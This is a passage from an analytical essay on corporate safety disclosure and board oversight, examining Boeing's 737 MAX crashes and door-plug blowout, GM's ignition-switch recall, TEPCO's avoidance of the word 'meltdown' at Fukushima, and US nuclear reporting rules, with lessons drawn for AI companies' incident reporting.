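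Before the first crash, the directors could plausibly say that nobody had told them of a problem. Afterwards they knew that a new aircraft had crashed and that a newspaper was questioning what Boeing had told pilots, but they still relied mainly on Muilenburg's assurances. Joel Friedlander, a lawyer for the pension funds that led the suit, said in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022) that it would be very difficult to prove that the directors had acted in bad faith before the Lion Air crash. His better argument was that between the crashes one or more of them should have seen the need for closer oversight and for grounding the aircraft, despite the enormous cost.

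To win, the shareholders also had to show that the directors had known they were falling short. Some of the evidence came from attempts to protect the board's reputation. After the second crash, David Calhoun, then the lead director, told journalists that the board had responded quickly to the Lion Air crash and had considered grounding the fleet. The board's records did not support his account. Because Calhoun had publicly claimed that the board took these steps, Zurn inferred that the directors knew they should have taken them.

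All of these were allegations, which Zurn accepted as true in order to decide whether the case could continue. The directors objected to how her opinion read and, in the *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, stressed that she had seen only a partial record. They said they were confident that the full record, including complete transcripts of Calhoun's remarks, would help them. The case settled two months after the opinion, so there was no trial to test the shareholders' claims or the directors' view of the record. A similar suit against General Motors' directors over faulty ignition switches had failed in 2015.

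After the opinion, the law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) advised directors to oversee "mission critical" product safety at board or committee level. It added that, for litigation, documenting this work in a form the company could show to shareholders might matter even more. This is sound legal advice, since a judge who finds no mention of safety in the minutes will tend to assume that nobody discussed it. But it also gives boards a reason to produce records of oversight whether or not the oversight is good.

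### The press release

About a month after the Lion Air crash, the Indonesian government published a report on it, and Boeing responded with a press release. The SEC (2022), which regulates American securities markets, later found that Muilenburg had edited and approved the release. In it, Boeing picked out facts from the report that suggested pilot error and poor maintenance, and assured readers that the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies".

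When Boeing issued the press release, an internal safety review had already concluded that MCAS posed an "airplane safety issue", and engineers had begun to redesign the software. The release mentioned neither fact. Boeing had by then sent its airline customers instructions on how pilots should respond to a faulty sensor. But investors and passengers who read the release would have thought that the evidence pointed to the airline, when Boeing's own specialists had found a problem with the aircraft.

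The facts that Muilenburg highlighted came from an official Indonesian report. The SEC objected to how Boeing selected them and to the reassurance it based on them. A lawyer or engineer who checked each fact against the report could have approved them all, because the misleading part was what Boeing left out. Catching the omission would have required someone who knew about the safety review and could insist that the release mention it. Disclosure controls alone would not have been enough because, according to the SEC, the man who approved the statement already knew about the safety problem.

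The directors were not well placed to correct Muilenburg. According to the shareholders, he was the board's main source of information about the crash, and he also shaped what the public heard.

He did something similar in April 2019, after the second crash, when regulators around the world had grounded the aircraft. He told analysts and reporters that there was "no surprise or gap" in how Boeing took the 737 MAX through certification, the process by which a regulator approves a new aircraft. The SEC found that he had seen information that called parts of that process into question.

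Boeing paid $200 million to settle the SEC's charges and Muilenburg paid $1 million, both without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC accused them of negligence, which is much easier to prove than the bad faith that shareholders must show in an oversight suit. The SEC's order, quoted in NYU Law's database of enforcement cases, concerns Boeing's "failure to exercise reasonable care" in what it told the public. An executive who carelessly approves a misleading statement can therefore face a penalty, but directors who carelessly fail to learn that it is misleading generally do not. However, the SEC acts for investors, and it arranged a fund to compensate them. The settlement came almost four years after the first press release, far too late to warn passengers.

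### What the settlement changed

The shareholders' suit ended with a payment of $237.5 million to Boeing and changes to how the company was governed. Friedlander told the court that the directors and officers had $550 million of liability insurance, more than the likely defendants could have paid themselves, and that they would not have settled if the shareholders had insisted on personal contributions. The lawyers therefore tried to get as much as possible from the insurers, and the directors' own money was never at stake. The payment covered little more than one per cent of the economic harm from grounding the fleet, which Boeing put at more than $20 billion.

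Friedlander said that the governance terms became a priority because insurance limited the money, and that the pension funds negotiated them separately with Boeing's lawyers and staff. Boeing had made some of the changes after the second crash, and the settlement turned them into commitments. An Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors would oversee the safety of Boeing's products, from design to operation. A new safety organisation inside the company would report to both the chief engineer and this committee, so it could reach the board without going through the chief executive. At least three directors had to have experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and the chief executive could no longer chair the board.

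Boeing also created the post of chief aerospace safety officer. The officer briefs the full board twice a year. Employees can raise concerns confidentially with an ombudsperson or use a reporting system called Speak Up. Some Boeing engineers need this protection more than most employees because they approve parts of the company's work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. Boeing pays these engineers, and a manager facing a delivery deadline can put pressure on them.

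One of the new rules is meant to keep the board from hearing about accidents late. Zurn quotes its goal, which is to tell the board or its safety committee about significant safety incidents and regulatory actions within 24 hours of Boeing learning of them, or as soon as reasonably practicable. If OpenAI had followed a similar rule, its directors would have heard about the Medicare breach in mid-August, about four weeks before the Australian agency did.

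The reforms that Zurn lists all concern how safety information reaches the directors. They do not cover who may edit a press release or who must check it against the findings of a safety review. The directors would now be more likely to notice a misleading statement, but the settlement, as Zurn summarises it, gave neither them nor the chief aerospace safety officer a formal role in approving the company's statements.

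### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 15,000 feet as the plane climbed out of Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills the space for an unused exit. Seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely.

The plug was missing the four bolts that should have held it in place. Spirit AeroSystems, a supplier, had delivered the fuselage to Boeing with defective rivets. Boeing workers took out the bolts and opened the plug so that the rivets could be repaired, but nobody working that day had experience with the job. They closed the plug without refitting the bolts and made no record of having opened it. Nobody did a quality inspection before the aircraft left the factory.

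Boeing's directors responded much faster than they had in 2018. The safety committee met within a day of the accident and twice more in the following week. On 18 January a group that was to include some of its members inspected the factory. Before the accident, the board had met at least every two months and discussed airplane safety every time. The safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and its members received reports on accidents, defects, debris left inside aircraft, poor record-keeping, and repairs to faulty work.

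The reforms were less effective against problems that developed slowly, such as errors in "stamping", in which a worker certifies that a manufacturing step is complete. Managers told the directors about these errors repeatedly. In 2022 they described new training, better tools and simpler instructions. In 2023 they reported that the error rate had stayed steady since 2021 and that their efforts had not yet brought any meaningful improvement. They blamed much of the problem on confusion among employees and promised more training and communication.

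The directors heard much less about the failure that led to the accident. They learned from compliance reports in 2022 and 2023 that Boeing had received letters of investigation and notices of corrective action from the FAA. Federal prosecutors later said that many FAA actions since 2019 had concerned Boeing's policy on removing parts. Workers are supposed to record each removal so that someone checks that the part is put back, but nobody recorded the removal of the four bolts. Zurn found nothing in the complaint to show that the directors knew what the FAA's letters were about. If they did not know, the reports had left out what the FAA was objecting to.

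Employees' warnings may not have reached the directors either. The shareholders described several cases in which Boeing had allegedly retaliated against whistleblowers. Zurn left these out of her analysis of the warning signs because the complaint did not claim that the board knew about them. The directors instead received statistics on Speak Up, which in December 2023 showed that employees had filed fewer reports than the year before. The fall could mean that employees had fewer concerns, or that fewer of them thought it was worth reporting them.

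An FAA expert panel found reasons to suspect that the second explanation was right. Congress had ordered the review in 2020, after the crashes, and the panel had collected most of its evidence before the door plug came off. It published its report in February 2024, after reading more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and interviewing more than 250 people. It found a disconnect between senior managers and the rest of the workforce over safety culture. Boeing had written the required safety procedures, but it kept changing them, and many employees did not understand them. Some employees doubted that Speak Up would keep their reports confidential or protect them from retaliation, and many preferred to report problems to their own manager. The panel also found that managers had a harder time interfering with the engineers who act for the FAA after Boeing reorganised them, but could still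 retaliate through decisions on matters such as pay.

These findings suggest that the reforms worked better near the top of the company than on the factory floor. The safety committee could request any report, but it depended on mechanics and inspectors to report the facts, and some of them did not trust the reporting system or know how to use it. More meetings do little to fix this. Directors might have learned more by talking to mechanics without their managers present, or by having someone from outside the company ask them, as the panel did.

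Later investigations confirmed that the missing bolts were part of a wider problem. In March 2024 the FAA completed an audit that found 97 alleged failures to comply with its rules, some of them at Spirit. In its final report of June 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, described the production errors behind the blowout as symptoms of "systemic nonconformance issues". The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken a 2021 agreement in which it had promised to improve its compliance. The evidence for this was less clear. A federal judge who rejected a plea deal based on that conclusion remarked that he could not tell exactly what Boeing had done to breach the agreement.

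### Why the second suit failed

The shareholders' new complaint contained 95 pages of reports that the directors had received on manufacturing problems, nearly all of which the shareholders called red flags. Zurn dismissed it in August 2026. She reasoned that, under the shareholders' argument, a board that asked for thorough reports would be creating evidence against itself. Many of the reports described general risks, or problems that had nothing to do with the door plug. Others described problems, such as stamping, that managers were already trying to fix. She called these yellow flags at most. A red flag has to show directors so clearly that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm that ignoring it would amount to knowingly neglecting their duty.

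The shareholders also sued thirteen current or former officers, but that claim failed without any ruling on what the officers had done. Zurn held that the directors could decide fairly whether Boeing should sue its officers, since the directors were not likely to be liable themselves. The duty that Laster extended to officers in 2023 is therefore hard for shareholders to enforce unless the board is compromised or wants to sue.

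Nelles, Traps and colleagues, whose law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, represented the defendants, emphasise the deference that Zurn showed to the directors. That is a fair reading of the law, but she had to decide whether the complaint gave grounds to infer bad faith, so her ruling is not evidence that the reforms made aircraft safer. Directors can act in good faith while a factory ships an aircraft with bolts missing. Legal claims over Boeing's statements have survived longer. Federal judges in Virginia have refused to dismiss two suits alleging that Boeing made misleading statements, and at least one of the suits concerns what it said about its safety oversight.

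For AI companies, the most important part of the ruling may be Zurn's distinction between legal risk and business risk. Directors may not knowingly let the company break the law, but they have wide freedom to decide how much business risk to accept. Zurn treated Boeing's monthly production targets as a business risk, even though the shareholders argued that the factory could not meet them safely. She also cited a 2022 ruling in a suit over the hacking of SolarWinds, a software company. The judge there noted that no Delaware court had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor a business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case in which one might.

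An AI company's decisions about how closely to monitor its agents during a test, or whether to delay a release for safety, look much like Boeing's decisions about production targets. Where no law governs such a decision, a Delaware judge would probably treat it as a business matter, and shareholders would struggle to hold the directors liable even if it turned out badly. A law requiring companies to report incidents would strengthen the duty of oversight, because directors who did nothing when they knew the company was hiding reportable incidents would be knowingly letting it break the law.

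## General Motors' ignition switch: lawyers, word choice and a late recall

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, as amended, requires manufacturers to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, within five working days of deciding that their vehicles have a safety defect. General Motors (GM) reported a dangerous ignition switch in February 2014, about ten years after its engineers first saw the fault.

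The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could knock it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), a Cobalt stalled this way on GM's test track in 2004.

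### Ten years of partial knowledge

GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, found that GM had warned its dealers, but not its customers, about the switch on 28 February 2005. GM told dealers that drivers could turn off the ignition by accident, and asked them to suggest that customers take unnecessary items off their key chains. The next day, engineers presented two possible solutions to a committee that considered changes to cars in production, but neither improved the switch itself.

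At the time, the engineers did not treat stalling as a safety problem. They had missed its connection with the airbags. Tim Murphy, the subcommittee's chairman, said at a hearing in June 2014 that GM did not link the airbag failures to the position of the ignition until 2009 (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016). GM then took another four years to link them to the switch.

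In 2006, GM had changed the switch but kept the old part number, so anyone who later compared older and newer Cobalts had no sign that the part was different. Valukas told a Senate committee (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014) that GM staff had noticed from 2007 that airbags were failing to inflate, and knew of a pattern by 2011. The investigations were sometimes feeble. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that a product safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot.

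The family of Brooke Melton, who had died in a Cobalt, sued GM, and an investigator working for them found the explanation by taking two ignition switches apart and comparing them. Murphy pointed out that GM had not done this in more than seven years of investigating the airbags.

Valukas wrote that the switch had gone through "an astonishing number of committees", as quoted in *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), a notice from NAFUSA, an association of former federal prosecutors. He could not work out who had made the decisions. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told him about the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan and then does little about it.

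He concluded that the board, Barra and the general counsel, Michael Millikin, had not known about the defect. According to MPR News, top executives learned of it only in December 2013. Diana DeGette, the senior Democrat at the House hearing, said this was "nothing to be proud of". She noted that the staff responsible for vehicle safety had reported to Barra, directly or through others, since 2011.

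### What the lawyers knew

GM's in-house lawyers learned about the crashes from the people suing the company. They had to estimate what each claim might cost and decide whether to settle it. Outside lawyers warned them that juries might award punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. That warning should have gone to Millikin, the head of the legal department, whatever the engineers thought of the switch, but it did not reach him. Harvard Law School's *Asleep at the Wheel* notes that the department ignored its own instructions to tell superiors about serious issues.

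GM's lawyers settled injury claims confidentially. Each settlement can make sense on its own, since a family may want privacy or quick payment and the company avoids a trial. But confidentiality also keeps evidence from other drivers and the regulator, and once a case is closed, its lawyers have little reason to keep asking what caused the crash.

In 2012 a newly recruited GM lawyer asked why the company had not recalled cars whose airbags were failing. According to Cooley's *DealBook Column Addresses Role of Counsel*, his colleagues were resigned to the engineers' slow pace, and he concluded, "We raise it with engineering and they decide."

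GM's lawyers had a partial defense. ACC Docket, a journal for in-house lawyers, argues that junior lawyers tend to follow the normal chain of command unless they are nearly certain of a problem. GM's lawyers also had no training to judge an ignition switch. They left the safety decision to the engineers, as many people would want, but the engineers had not decided anything, and the lawyers knew that people had died. A company that leaves safety decisions to technical staff also needs a rule about whom to tell when those staff don't decide.

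### Words to avoid

GM had also taught its staff to write about safety in a way that made warnings harder to recognise. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), which settled the regulator's case against GM, includes slides from a January 2008 training session for engineers. One slide lists dozens of "judgment words" to keep out of reports and presentations. The list includes words engineers need to describe a safety problem, such as "defect", "safety related", "serious", "dangerous", "failure" and "problem", along with absurd terms such as "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus".

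The next slide offers replacements. Instead of "problem", engineers should write "issue, condition, matter". A defect becomes something that "does not perform to design".

Part of the advice was good. The slides contrast comments from drivers of company cars, such as "Dangerous ... almost caused accident", with a description of windshield wipers that ran for three or four seconds and then quit for seven or eight minutes. The description is far more useful to an engineer, but the word "dangerous" helps a busy manager decide which report to read first. GM could have asked for both the measurements and the driver's opinion of the danger.

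GM made the reason for the rules clear in the slides, which asked employees to imagine their words in a major newspaper or on television and reproduced awkward internal memos from DaimlerChrysler and Ford. Concern about publicity and lawsuits was therefore shaping engineers' notes long before any press officer saw them. A memo about a "condition" would already be toned down when it reached the press office.

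The vocabulary also mattered legally, because a carmaker must notify NHTSA once it decides that a "defect" is "related to motor vehicle safety". Engineers who followed the guidelines would have avoided the words that describe a reportable fault. A slide shown earlier in the same session had listed "not recognizing buds of problems" as a reason recalls happen.

The 2008 slides came too late to explain why GM failed to act in 2005, and nobody has shown how much they delayed the recall afterwards. But GM was already avoiding certain words before 2008. MPR News reports that the company kept "stall" out of a bulletin to dealers because it was a "hot" word, although the February 2005 notice had used it. According to Harvard Law School, many employees believed that the legal department did not want them to take notes at meetings about the switch. Employees who believed this would have written less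 down, whether or not the lawyers had said it.

### When the five days begin

The reporting deadline starts to run only when the company decides that it has a safety defect. Complaints, crashes and even deaths do not trigger it by themselves. A company can therefore delay its report by delaying that decision, and each further test gives it a respectable reason to do so.

The responsible group at GM met on 17 December 2013 but did not agree to report the switch. In remarks on the case, NHTSA (2014) complained that someone at GM had asked what the rush was. The group did not meet again until 31 January, more than six weeks later, when it decided to report. GM notified NHTSA on 7 February, five working days after that meeting, which was on time if the deadline is counted from GM's own decision.

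NHTSA did not accept that count, and GM admitted in the consent order that it had missed the deadline. The order doesn't specify when GM should have decided. Federal prosecutors later dated GM's failure to disclose the defect from the spring of 2012, and GM admitted to it. The law requires a company to make its decision in good faith, which gives a regulator some basis for arguing that the decision should have come sooner. But the regulator can argue this only after it has learned of the defect and read the company's records, when the delay has already caused harm.

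To prevent a repeat, the order bars GM from postponing a meeting about a recall on the grounds that it has not yet found the precise cause or a remedy. Most of the order lasted three years, but this commitment is permanent. A similar rule would have removed OpenAI's main reason for taking 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach.

For a year, GM also had to give NHTSA a monthly list of every safety issue that its investigators were considering in cars on American roads. This probably did more to address postponed decisions than a shorter deadline could have, because the regulator could see the cases that GM had not decided. The U.S. Department of Transportation says that NHTSA looked at airbag failures in Cobalts in 2007 and 2010, and each time decided that it lacked the data to open a formal investigation. A House committee later criticised NHTSA for missing opportunities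 of its own, so better information might not have been enough.

### Penalties and repairs

GM paid NHTSA a $35 million civil penalty for the late report, or about $16 for each of the roughly 2.19 million cars in the American recall. This was the most the law allowed, because it set a penalty of up to $7,000 per vehicle but capped the total for a related series of violations. Without the cap, the maximum would have exceeded $15 billion.

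The criminal case cost GM more. In September 2015 it agreed to forfeit $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges and later drop them if the company keeps its promises. Prosecutors accused GM of wire fraud and of a scheme to conceal the defect from NHTSA. Bloomberg (2015) reported that they charged no individuals.

GM initially linked at least 13 deaths to the switch and had acknowledged 15 by the time of the criminal settlement. The compensation fund it set up under the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries, according to IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015). The two death counts are not strictly comparable, because the fund was deciding whom to compensate, but anyone who relied on GM's count would have had a very different idea of the disaster's scale.

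GM dismissed 15 employees, including a vice president for regulatory affairs and a senior lawyer in charge of product liability cases, and disciplined five more. It appointed Jeff Boyer to a new post as head of global vehicle safety. The consent order required him to attend monthly meetings with NHTSA unless he had a compelling reason to be absent, which gave the regulator a named person to question. GM set up a programme for employees to report safety concerns and promised to protect them from retaliation. It also had to retrain staff and expressly disavow the advice in the 2008 slides.

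Unlike Boeing's later settlement with its shareholders, GM's criminal settlement covered the company's public statements. An independent monitor reviewed GM's policies on safety-related public statements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (2015). The monitor also examined how GM passed allegations and engineering analyses from lawsuits to the people who decided on recalls. If that procedure had worked in 2011 or 2012, the legal department would have been one of GM's best sources of warnings.

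### Why the directors were not liable

Shareholders sued GM's directors for failing in their duty of oversight. Sam Glasscock, a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, dismissed the suit in June 2015. He wrote that the shareholders had not shown "red flags that the board consciously ignored", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *GM Directors Off the Hook; Court Nixes Investors’ Lawsuit Over Ignition Switch* (2015). GM had a system for assessing risk, and the shareholders could not show that the directors had acted in bad faith.

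The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in February 2016, in a short order that adopted Glasscock's reasons. Leo Strine, who took part in that decision as chief justice, wrote the opinion reviving the Blue Bell suit three years later. The two results can be reconciled because Blue Bell's board allegedly had no system for learning about food safety problems, while GM's board had a system for learning about risks but was not told about the switch through it.

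The failure of communication that delayed the recall also protected GM's board in court. If an engineer had written to the directors in 2011 about the airbags and they had done nothing, the shareholders would have had a much better case. This gives directors an odd incentive to stay uninformed. Honest directors will want the news anyway, but the threat of a shareholders' suit gives them little extra reason to seek it.

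Lawsuits by victims did more good. The Melton family's claim exposed the fault that GM's own investigators had missed, though only after about ten years, and only because the family hired someone to take the switch apart. A company that relies on such suits to find its dangerous products will find them only after customers have been hurt.

### An inquiry led by lawyers

Valukas chaired Jenner & Block, a law firm that already worked for GM. His team conducted more than 350 interviews in about 70 days and told employees that they were confidential and would help GM obtain legal advice. The report is marked on its cover as protected by attorney-client privilege and as attorney work product, meaning material that lawyers prepare for litigation. GM still gave the report to Congress, prosecutors and NHTSA, and it became public. The consent order had required GM to give NHTSA a complete copy.

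In January 2015 a federal judge, Jesse Furman, ruled that GM did not have to give the notes from Valukas's interviews to people suing over the switch, Courthouse News reported. GM had already produced the documents cited in the report, and Furman ordered it to name the witnesses the report had left unnamed. The victims' lawyers could therefore question the same people Valukas had interviewed, but could not check his conclusions against what those people had told him.

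Without this protection, employees who may lose their jobs or face charges might say very little, because the other side could read every word. A company accused of a crime also needs frank legal advice, and lawyers are often better than engineers at establishing who knew what and when. Privilege does not have to prevent a critical report, since Valukas's was hard on GM's lawyers as well as its engineers.

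Valukas's findings are hard to check. He found no deliberate cover-up, and GM put "no conspiracy or cover-up" at the top of its press release. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, replied that the report amounted to "a corporate defense against criminal charges" and left out evidence that senior managers had regarded stalling as a safety defect. The Melton family's lawyers said that GM's documents showed a cover-up. Murphy noted that the report did not settle whether GM's lawyers had knowingly withheld evidence in earlier suits.

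The following year, prosecutors charged GM with a scheme to conceal the defect. They addressed the settlement letter to Valukas and two of his colleagues, who were now representing GM. The charge covered less than two years of a much longer history, so it does not prove Valukas wrong about the rest. But an investigator whose firm also defends the company has a conflict of interest, and outsiders could not resolve their doubts by reading the interviews.

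Lawyers should lead when the main question is whether the company or its employees broke the law. They are a poor choice to run the first inquiry into what happened and who is still in danger, because that inquiry must produce records that engineers, regulators and victims can use. Legal privilege does not protect the underlying facts, so a company can warn drivers that a switch slips while its lawyers work out who is to blame.

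The safety staff could run the technical inquiry and keep ordinary records, while the lawyers ran a separate inquiry into liability. Opponents in court could obtain the technical records, and some employees would write less openly, but the company's lawyers could not stop the technical work by declining to widen their own. If legal advisers at OpenAI did resist a broader look at its agents' activities, as Reuters' sources said and the company denied, this arrangement would have let the investigators continue without them.

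## Nuclear power: fixed reporting deadlines and TEPCO's avoidance of the word "meltdown"

GM used a training session to teach its engineers which words to avoid. At Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), a public relations employee gave a similar instruction during a news conference.

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off almost all electricity at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where three reactors had been running. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, and without power the staff could not cool it properly. On the evening of 14 March, Sakae Muto, a TEPCO vice president, was taking reporters' questions when an employee passed him a handwritten note and whispered that the prime minister's office did not want him to use certain words. One was the Japanese term for "core melt", which English-language newspapers usually translate as "meltdown". The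 employee later said the order had come directly from TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu.

TEPCO admitted on 15 May that the core of one reactor had melted, and on 24 May that the cores of the other two had at least partly melted. In 2016 it asked three lawyers to find out why it had not said so earlier. Their report, *検証結果報告書* ("Report on the Results of the Verification"; Tanaka, Sasaki and Nagasaki, 2016), drew on about 70 interviews, transcripts of TEPCO's internal video conferences and logs of the documents its staff had opened.

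### Five per cent

Japan already had rules that should have made the word "meltdown" hard to avoid. A law passed after a 1999 accident at a uranium plant required the head of a nuclear station to notify national and local authorities of certain events, and TEPCO's emergency manual set a target of 15 minutes for doing so. The station head did not need the consent of TEPCO's head office, the regulator or the prime minister. The notification form listed the events, including "core melt", so that he could circle one.

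Because reactors differ, the law let each power company set its own numerical threshold for a core melt. TEPCO chose 5 per cent of the core's radioactive gases escaping from the fuel, and told the regulator. Engineers estimate this share from radiation levels around the reactor. If every metal tube holding the fuel burst but the fuel stayed solid, no more than about 2 per cent would escape, so a reading above 5 per cent meant that fuel had begun to melt.

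The sensors started working again early on 14 March. At 5.03 a.m., 43 minutes after the first reading, the station told the authorities that about 25 per cent of the core of Unit 3 was damaged. At 7.18 it reported 55 per cent for Unit 1, and the next afternoon 33 per cent for Unit 2. None of these notices called the damage a core melt, although the station's other notices that week stated which listed event had occurred.

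Some employees said they had not looked at the manual, but the logs show that a member of the team preparing the notices printed it on the morning of 13 March and that a colleague who drafted them opened it five hours later. Tanaka and colleagues concluded that the staff had consulted the manual and had probably avoided the term on purpose. The station faxed its notices to local governments, so reporters were likely to learn what was in them. The lawyers found no written order, but many employees remembered hearing from others that the company should not acknowledge a core melt in public.

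Those employees may have been trying to help. The people who drafted the station chief's notices already had a good idea of what head office wanted, so nobody had to forbid him from circling the event on the form.

At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another TEPCO plant, most of the guides that engineers used to estimate core damage included a reminder that any figure above 5 per cent was a reportable event, but the guides at Fukushima Daiichi did not. The lawyers thought the Fukushima staff might have written "core melt" if their guides had included it.

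### Two months, then five years

TEPCO's managers spoke more freely among themselves. Shortly before the news conference on 14 March, Muto discussed on the internal video link how soon the fuel in Unit 2 would melt, and a senior technical adviser said Units 1 and 3 had already melted. In public, the company said on 28 March that it could not rule out melting but had little data. On 8 April it said the fuel was unlikely to be melting.

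TEPCO had a partial defence. Nobody could see into the reactors, and reporters seemed to be asking whether the cores had collapsed on a large scale, which a reading above 5 per cent did not prove. The company could not collect the data for a full analysis until radiation around the reactors had fallen, and the lawyers accepted that this work could reasonably take until May. They thought TEPCO could arguably have acknowledged the melting sooner, but declined to say whether it should have. However, the missing data only prevented TEPCO from saying how much fuel had melted. On 14 March it could have announced that two reactors had passed its own threshold for reporting a core melt and that it did not yet know the extent of the damage.

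A technical committee in Niigata, the prefecture where the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant stands, later asked TEPCO why it had not recognised the melting earlier. For years, TEPCO kept answering, wrongly, that the term "meltdown" had no definition. On 24 February 2016, it acknowledged that its manual defined the term.

TEPCO's own investigators knew about Shimizu's order because they had interviewed the public relations employee for the company's 2012 report on the accident. They left the order out because they considered it unimportant, and only a few people in the company knew of it. By December of that year, an outside committee was meeting to monitor TEPCO's reforms. TEPCO gave it a long table, *事故当初における当社の公表/通報内容、および官邸・政府の公表内容* (2012), which compared the early announcements by the company and the government. The table sorted TEPCO's failures into mistaken facts, too little effort to publish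 quickly, and delays while it consulted outsiders, categories that did not easily cover a president's order about what not to say.

After the lawyers reported, TEPCO (2016) apologised for its "previous leadership" and said that the monitoring committee was overseeing improvements in how it communicated. The committee's chairman had once run the American nuclear regulator. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, Naomi Hirose, by then TEPCO's president, admitted that the company had concealed the meltdowns.

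### The prime minister's office

On 12 March TEPCO had released a photograph of Unit 1's exploded building without warning the prime minister's office. The prime minister, Naoto Kan, and his chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, let TEPCO's staff know they were displeased. Shimizu went to see both men the next afternoon. When he returned, he told a manager to clear press releases with the prime minister's office before issuing them.

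Tanaka and colleagues inferred that Shimizu had come away believing that the office wanted him to be careful about acknowledging a core melt. They interviewed him several times but could not find out who had said what to him, because his memory seemed to have faded and the colleagues who went with him could not settle the matter. The Japan Times (2016) reported the conclusion as a high likelihood of government pressure. AP stressed the lack of direct evidence and carried Edano's denial that he or Kan had ordered or requested any such thing. Edano found the timing suspicious, a month before an election. He also complained, in *DPJ leaders deny urging cover-up of Fukushima meltdown*, that the lawyers were irresponsible not to establish who had instructed Shimizu. The complaint was reasonable, but it does not explain why TEPCO's employee told Muto that the instruction came from Edano's side.

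There is better evidence that the government controlled when TEPCO made announcements. On the morning of 14 March, the station chief notified the authorities of abnormal pressure in Unit 3. The station had a press release ready, but employees said on the video link that the prime minister's office and the regulator were holding back all news of the event. The regulator was also worried about publicity, and on 12 March it had replaced its main spokesman at news conferences after he partly acknowledged that a core was melting.

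The government also influenced the wording later. On 10 April TEPCO staff recorded an instruction from the economy minister to say "melting of fuel pellets" instead of "core melt", because "core melt" might suggest that an entire core had melted. On 18 April the regulator said that fuel pellets in all three reactors appeared to have melted. TEPCO could then have said the same without upsetting the government, but on 20 April it told reporters that it could not confirm this. Government pressure may explain much of TEPCO's caution in March, but not the last month of delay.

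At Fukushima, notifying the authorities worked better than informing the public. The station chief sent the notice about Unit 3's pressure while the press release was still waiting for approval. The lawyers thought that leaving out "core melt" had almost no effect on the evacuation orders, because specialists at the regulator knew what the percentages meant. Local officials and residents could not be expected to know how serious a figure such as 55 per cent core damage was without an explanation.

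In 2012, Japan changed the listed event from melting of the core to damage to the core. Under the new wording, the percentages that TEPCO sent on 14 March would clearly have described a reportable event. The old law also left it unclear whether the station had to report further listed events once the government had declared a nuclear emergency, which it had already done because of a different event by the time the sensors worked. According to *TEPCO head blamed for late mention of 'meltdown'*, the lawyers found that the late acknowledgement broke no law.

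### The American list

The United States has a longer list and says more clearly what a company must report after its first call. In 1980, the year after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided to require companies to telephone it about certain serious events within an hour. The present rule is section 50.72 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, or 10 CFR 50.72. The online edition of the code prints it as eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. The main deadlines are these:

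| Event | Deadline for telling the NRC |
|---|---|
| The company declares an emergency | Immediately after it tells state or local agencies, and within one hour of the declaration |
| Staff depart from the plant's operating limits, as the rules permit in an emergency | One hour |
| Unplanned emergency shutdown of a running reactor | Four hours |
| The company plans a news release, or notifies another government agency, about an event that affects health, safety or the environment | Four hours |
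| Serious damage to the plant or one of its main safety barriers | Eight hours |
| A radioactively contaminated person goes to an outside hospital | Eight hours |

If a reactor shuts itself down unexpectedly at 3 a.m., the company must tell the NRC by 7 a.m. Nobody has to decide first whether the shutdown was serious, who was to blame or how it will look. The regulation places the duty on the company, but in practice the manager in charge of the control room usually makes the call or tells a colleague to make it, quite possibly before anyone in the press office is awake. The regulator hears about the shutdown before a publicist could suggest waiting for more facts. If the call were late, the company would have to explain the delay, which anyone could check against the plant's own instruments.

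For most of these events the deadline runs from the event itself, whereas GM's five days began only when the company decided that it had a defect. The emergency deadline is weaker because it runs from the company's own declaration. Some items on the list also require judgement, such as whether damage to a safety barrier is "serious", while others, such as an ambulance leaving for the hospital, are simple matters of fact.

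After the first call, the company must immediately report any worsening of the plant's condition, the results of further assessments, and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". An American operator in TEPCO's position would therefore have had to report the new readings whether or not an emergency had already been declared. Under this rule, a company cannot use its own confusion as a reason to wait, as OpenAI did for 29 days before it contacted Services Australia.

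The deadline for planned news releases makes publicity a reason to notify the NRC, which says it needs accurate information in time to respond to heightened public concern. A staff memo of January 1984, summarised in the NRC's *Clarification of 10 CFR 50.72 with respect to Maine Yankee*, said that routine releases of radioactive material did not count. Companies did have to report an accidental release, however small, if they issued a news release about it or told another agency. The rule does not let the NRC approve news releases, so a company could still publish a statement as misleading as Boeing's after the Lion Air crash, but the NRC would have an account of the event to compare it with.

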